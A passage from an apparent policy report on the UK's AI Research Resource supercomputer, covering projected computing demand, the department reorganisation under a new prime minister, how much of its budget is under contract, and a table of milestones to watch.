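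Even at the full 420 AI exaFLOPS, the AIRR would supply only a small part of the computing Britain is expected to need. Salmon reports a forecast by the consultancy Technopolis that British demand for AI computing will grow about thirtyfold, from between 33 and 40 billion H100 hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031. An AIRR of that size would equal about 106,000 H100 chips, or 930 million hours a year, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the forecast.

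Most of that demand is commercial, and companies will meet it with private data centres. Academics depend much more on public machines. The same research found that these provide just under a third of the computing academics use, though Technopolis's survey probably over-represents people who already use national machines. London Economics evaluated the AIRR's first phase and found that it had enough capacity for its users during the period studied, but also found signs that the machines were starting to limit demand. A year's delay to the new supercomputer would therefore matter more in 2028 than it would have in 2025.

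### The project after Starmer and DSIT

Andy Burnham became prime minister on 21 July 2026, four days after DSIT began its search for a host. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister* that Burnham abolished DSIT and moved most of its work to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade under Jonathan Reynolds. Kendall, who had launched the AI Hardware Plan, lost her post, and Patrick Vallance stepped down as science minister. Narayan kept the AI brief and began attending cabinet.

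The project carried on with little visible interruption. Officials updated the host notice on 29 July, still in DSIT's name, and kept the August deadline. Narayan visited the EPCC building site in September. In November the new department published London Economics' evaluation, along with a report that put the return on public AI computing at about £6 for every £1 spent. The department commissioned that estimate, but ministers can use it to argue their case to the Treasury. The December contracts are stronger evidence of commitment because they bind the government to spend money.

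The government's website now labels both the DSIT plan and the Compute Roadmap as publications of the Starmer government, but the Cabinet Office's December progress report treats the plan as current policy.

It is now harder to tell which department is responsible. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade and the Cabinet Office jointly announced the chip contracts. Two days later, the Cabinet Office led the progress report, with the business department, UKRI and ARIA. The business department took over DSIT's remit, so it probably holds the £750 million, though this is not in either announcement. Under the host notice, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology makes the final choice of site, but that post no longer exists, so Reynolds has presumably inherited the decision.

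Surviving Burnham's arrival is a limited test, because he and Starmer belong to the same party. The exascale machine fell when a different party took power. How well the AI machine would survive that depends on how much of its budget is under contract by then:

- **Under contract:** £146.8 million, just under 20 per cent. A later government could cancel these contracts, but it might have to pay compensation.
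- **Budgeted but not under contract:** about £603 million, if the machine's money comes from the AIRR's Spending Review allocation, as seems likely. The Starmer government planned another review for 2027, which could change the later years.
- **Not yet budgeted:** running costs after March 2030, and any quantum module.

The second phase is due in the financial year starting in April 2029, and the next general election must take place by August 2029. If ministers have not signed the £250 million contract before the election, a new government could drop the second phase as easily as Labour dropped the exascale machine. Britain would then be left with a 10-megawatt machine with a large share of experimental chips and far fewer ordinary GPUs than researchers had expected.

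### The dates to watch

The choice of host is the first event that could show the project is late. DSIT gave no date for it, but if no host has been chosen by the end of spring 2027, only a site with an empty hall and spare power could open anything substantial in early 2028. The dates marked "official" below come from the government, and the others are estimates of when each step must happen to meet them.

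| When | Milestone | What a delay would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| By spring 2027 | The government names a host | The first phase will be late or very small |
| By mid-2027 | A supplier signs a contract for the established chips | The inference chips may open without enough GPUs beside them |
| 2027 | The Spending Review confirms the AIRR's later budgets | The second phase may shrink |
| Late 2027 | The three chip companies deliver servers for testing | The designs or their factories are behind schedule |
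| Early 2028 (official) | The first phase opens | Officials will have less experience to guide the £250 million purchase |
| December 2028 (official) | The host has its security certificates | Sensitive research will have to go elsewhere |
| By early 2029 | Suppliers sign contracts for the £250 million of later hardware | The second phase depends on the election |
| April 2029 to March 2030 (official) | The second phase opens | The AIRR will probably miss 420 AI exaFLOPS |

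Some evidence of progress should appear before ministers announce anything. A new data centre usually needs planning permission, and councils publish applications. Universities often publish minutes of meetings where they approve large buildings. A government notice that it is buying established chips would also be useful, but it may never publish one, because the Edinburgh machine was exempt from the Procurement Act.
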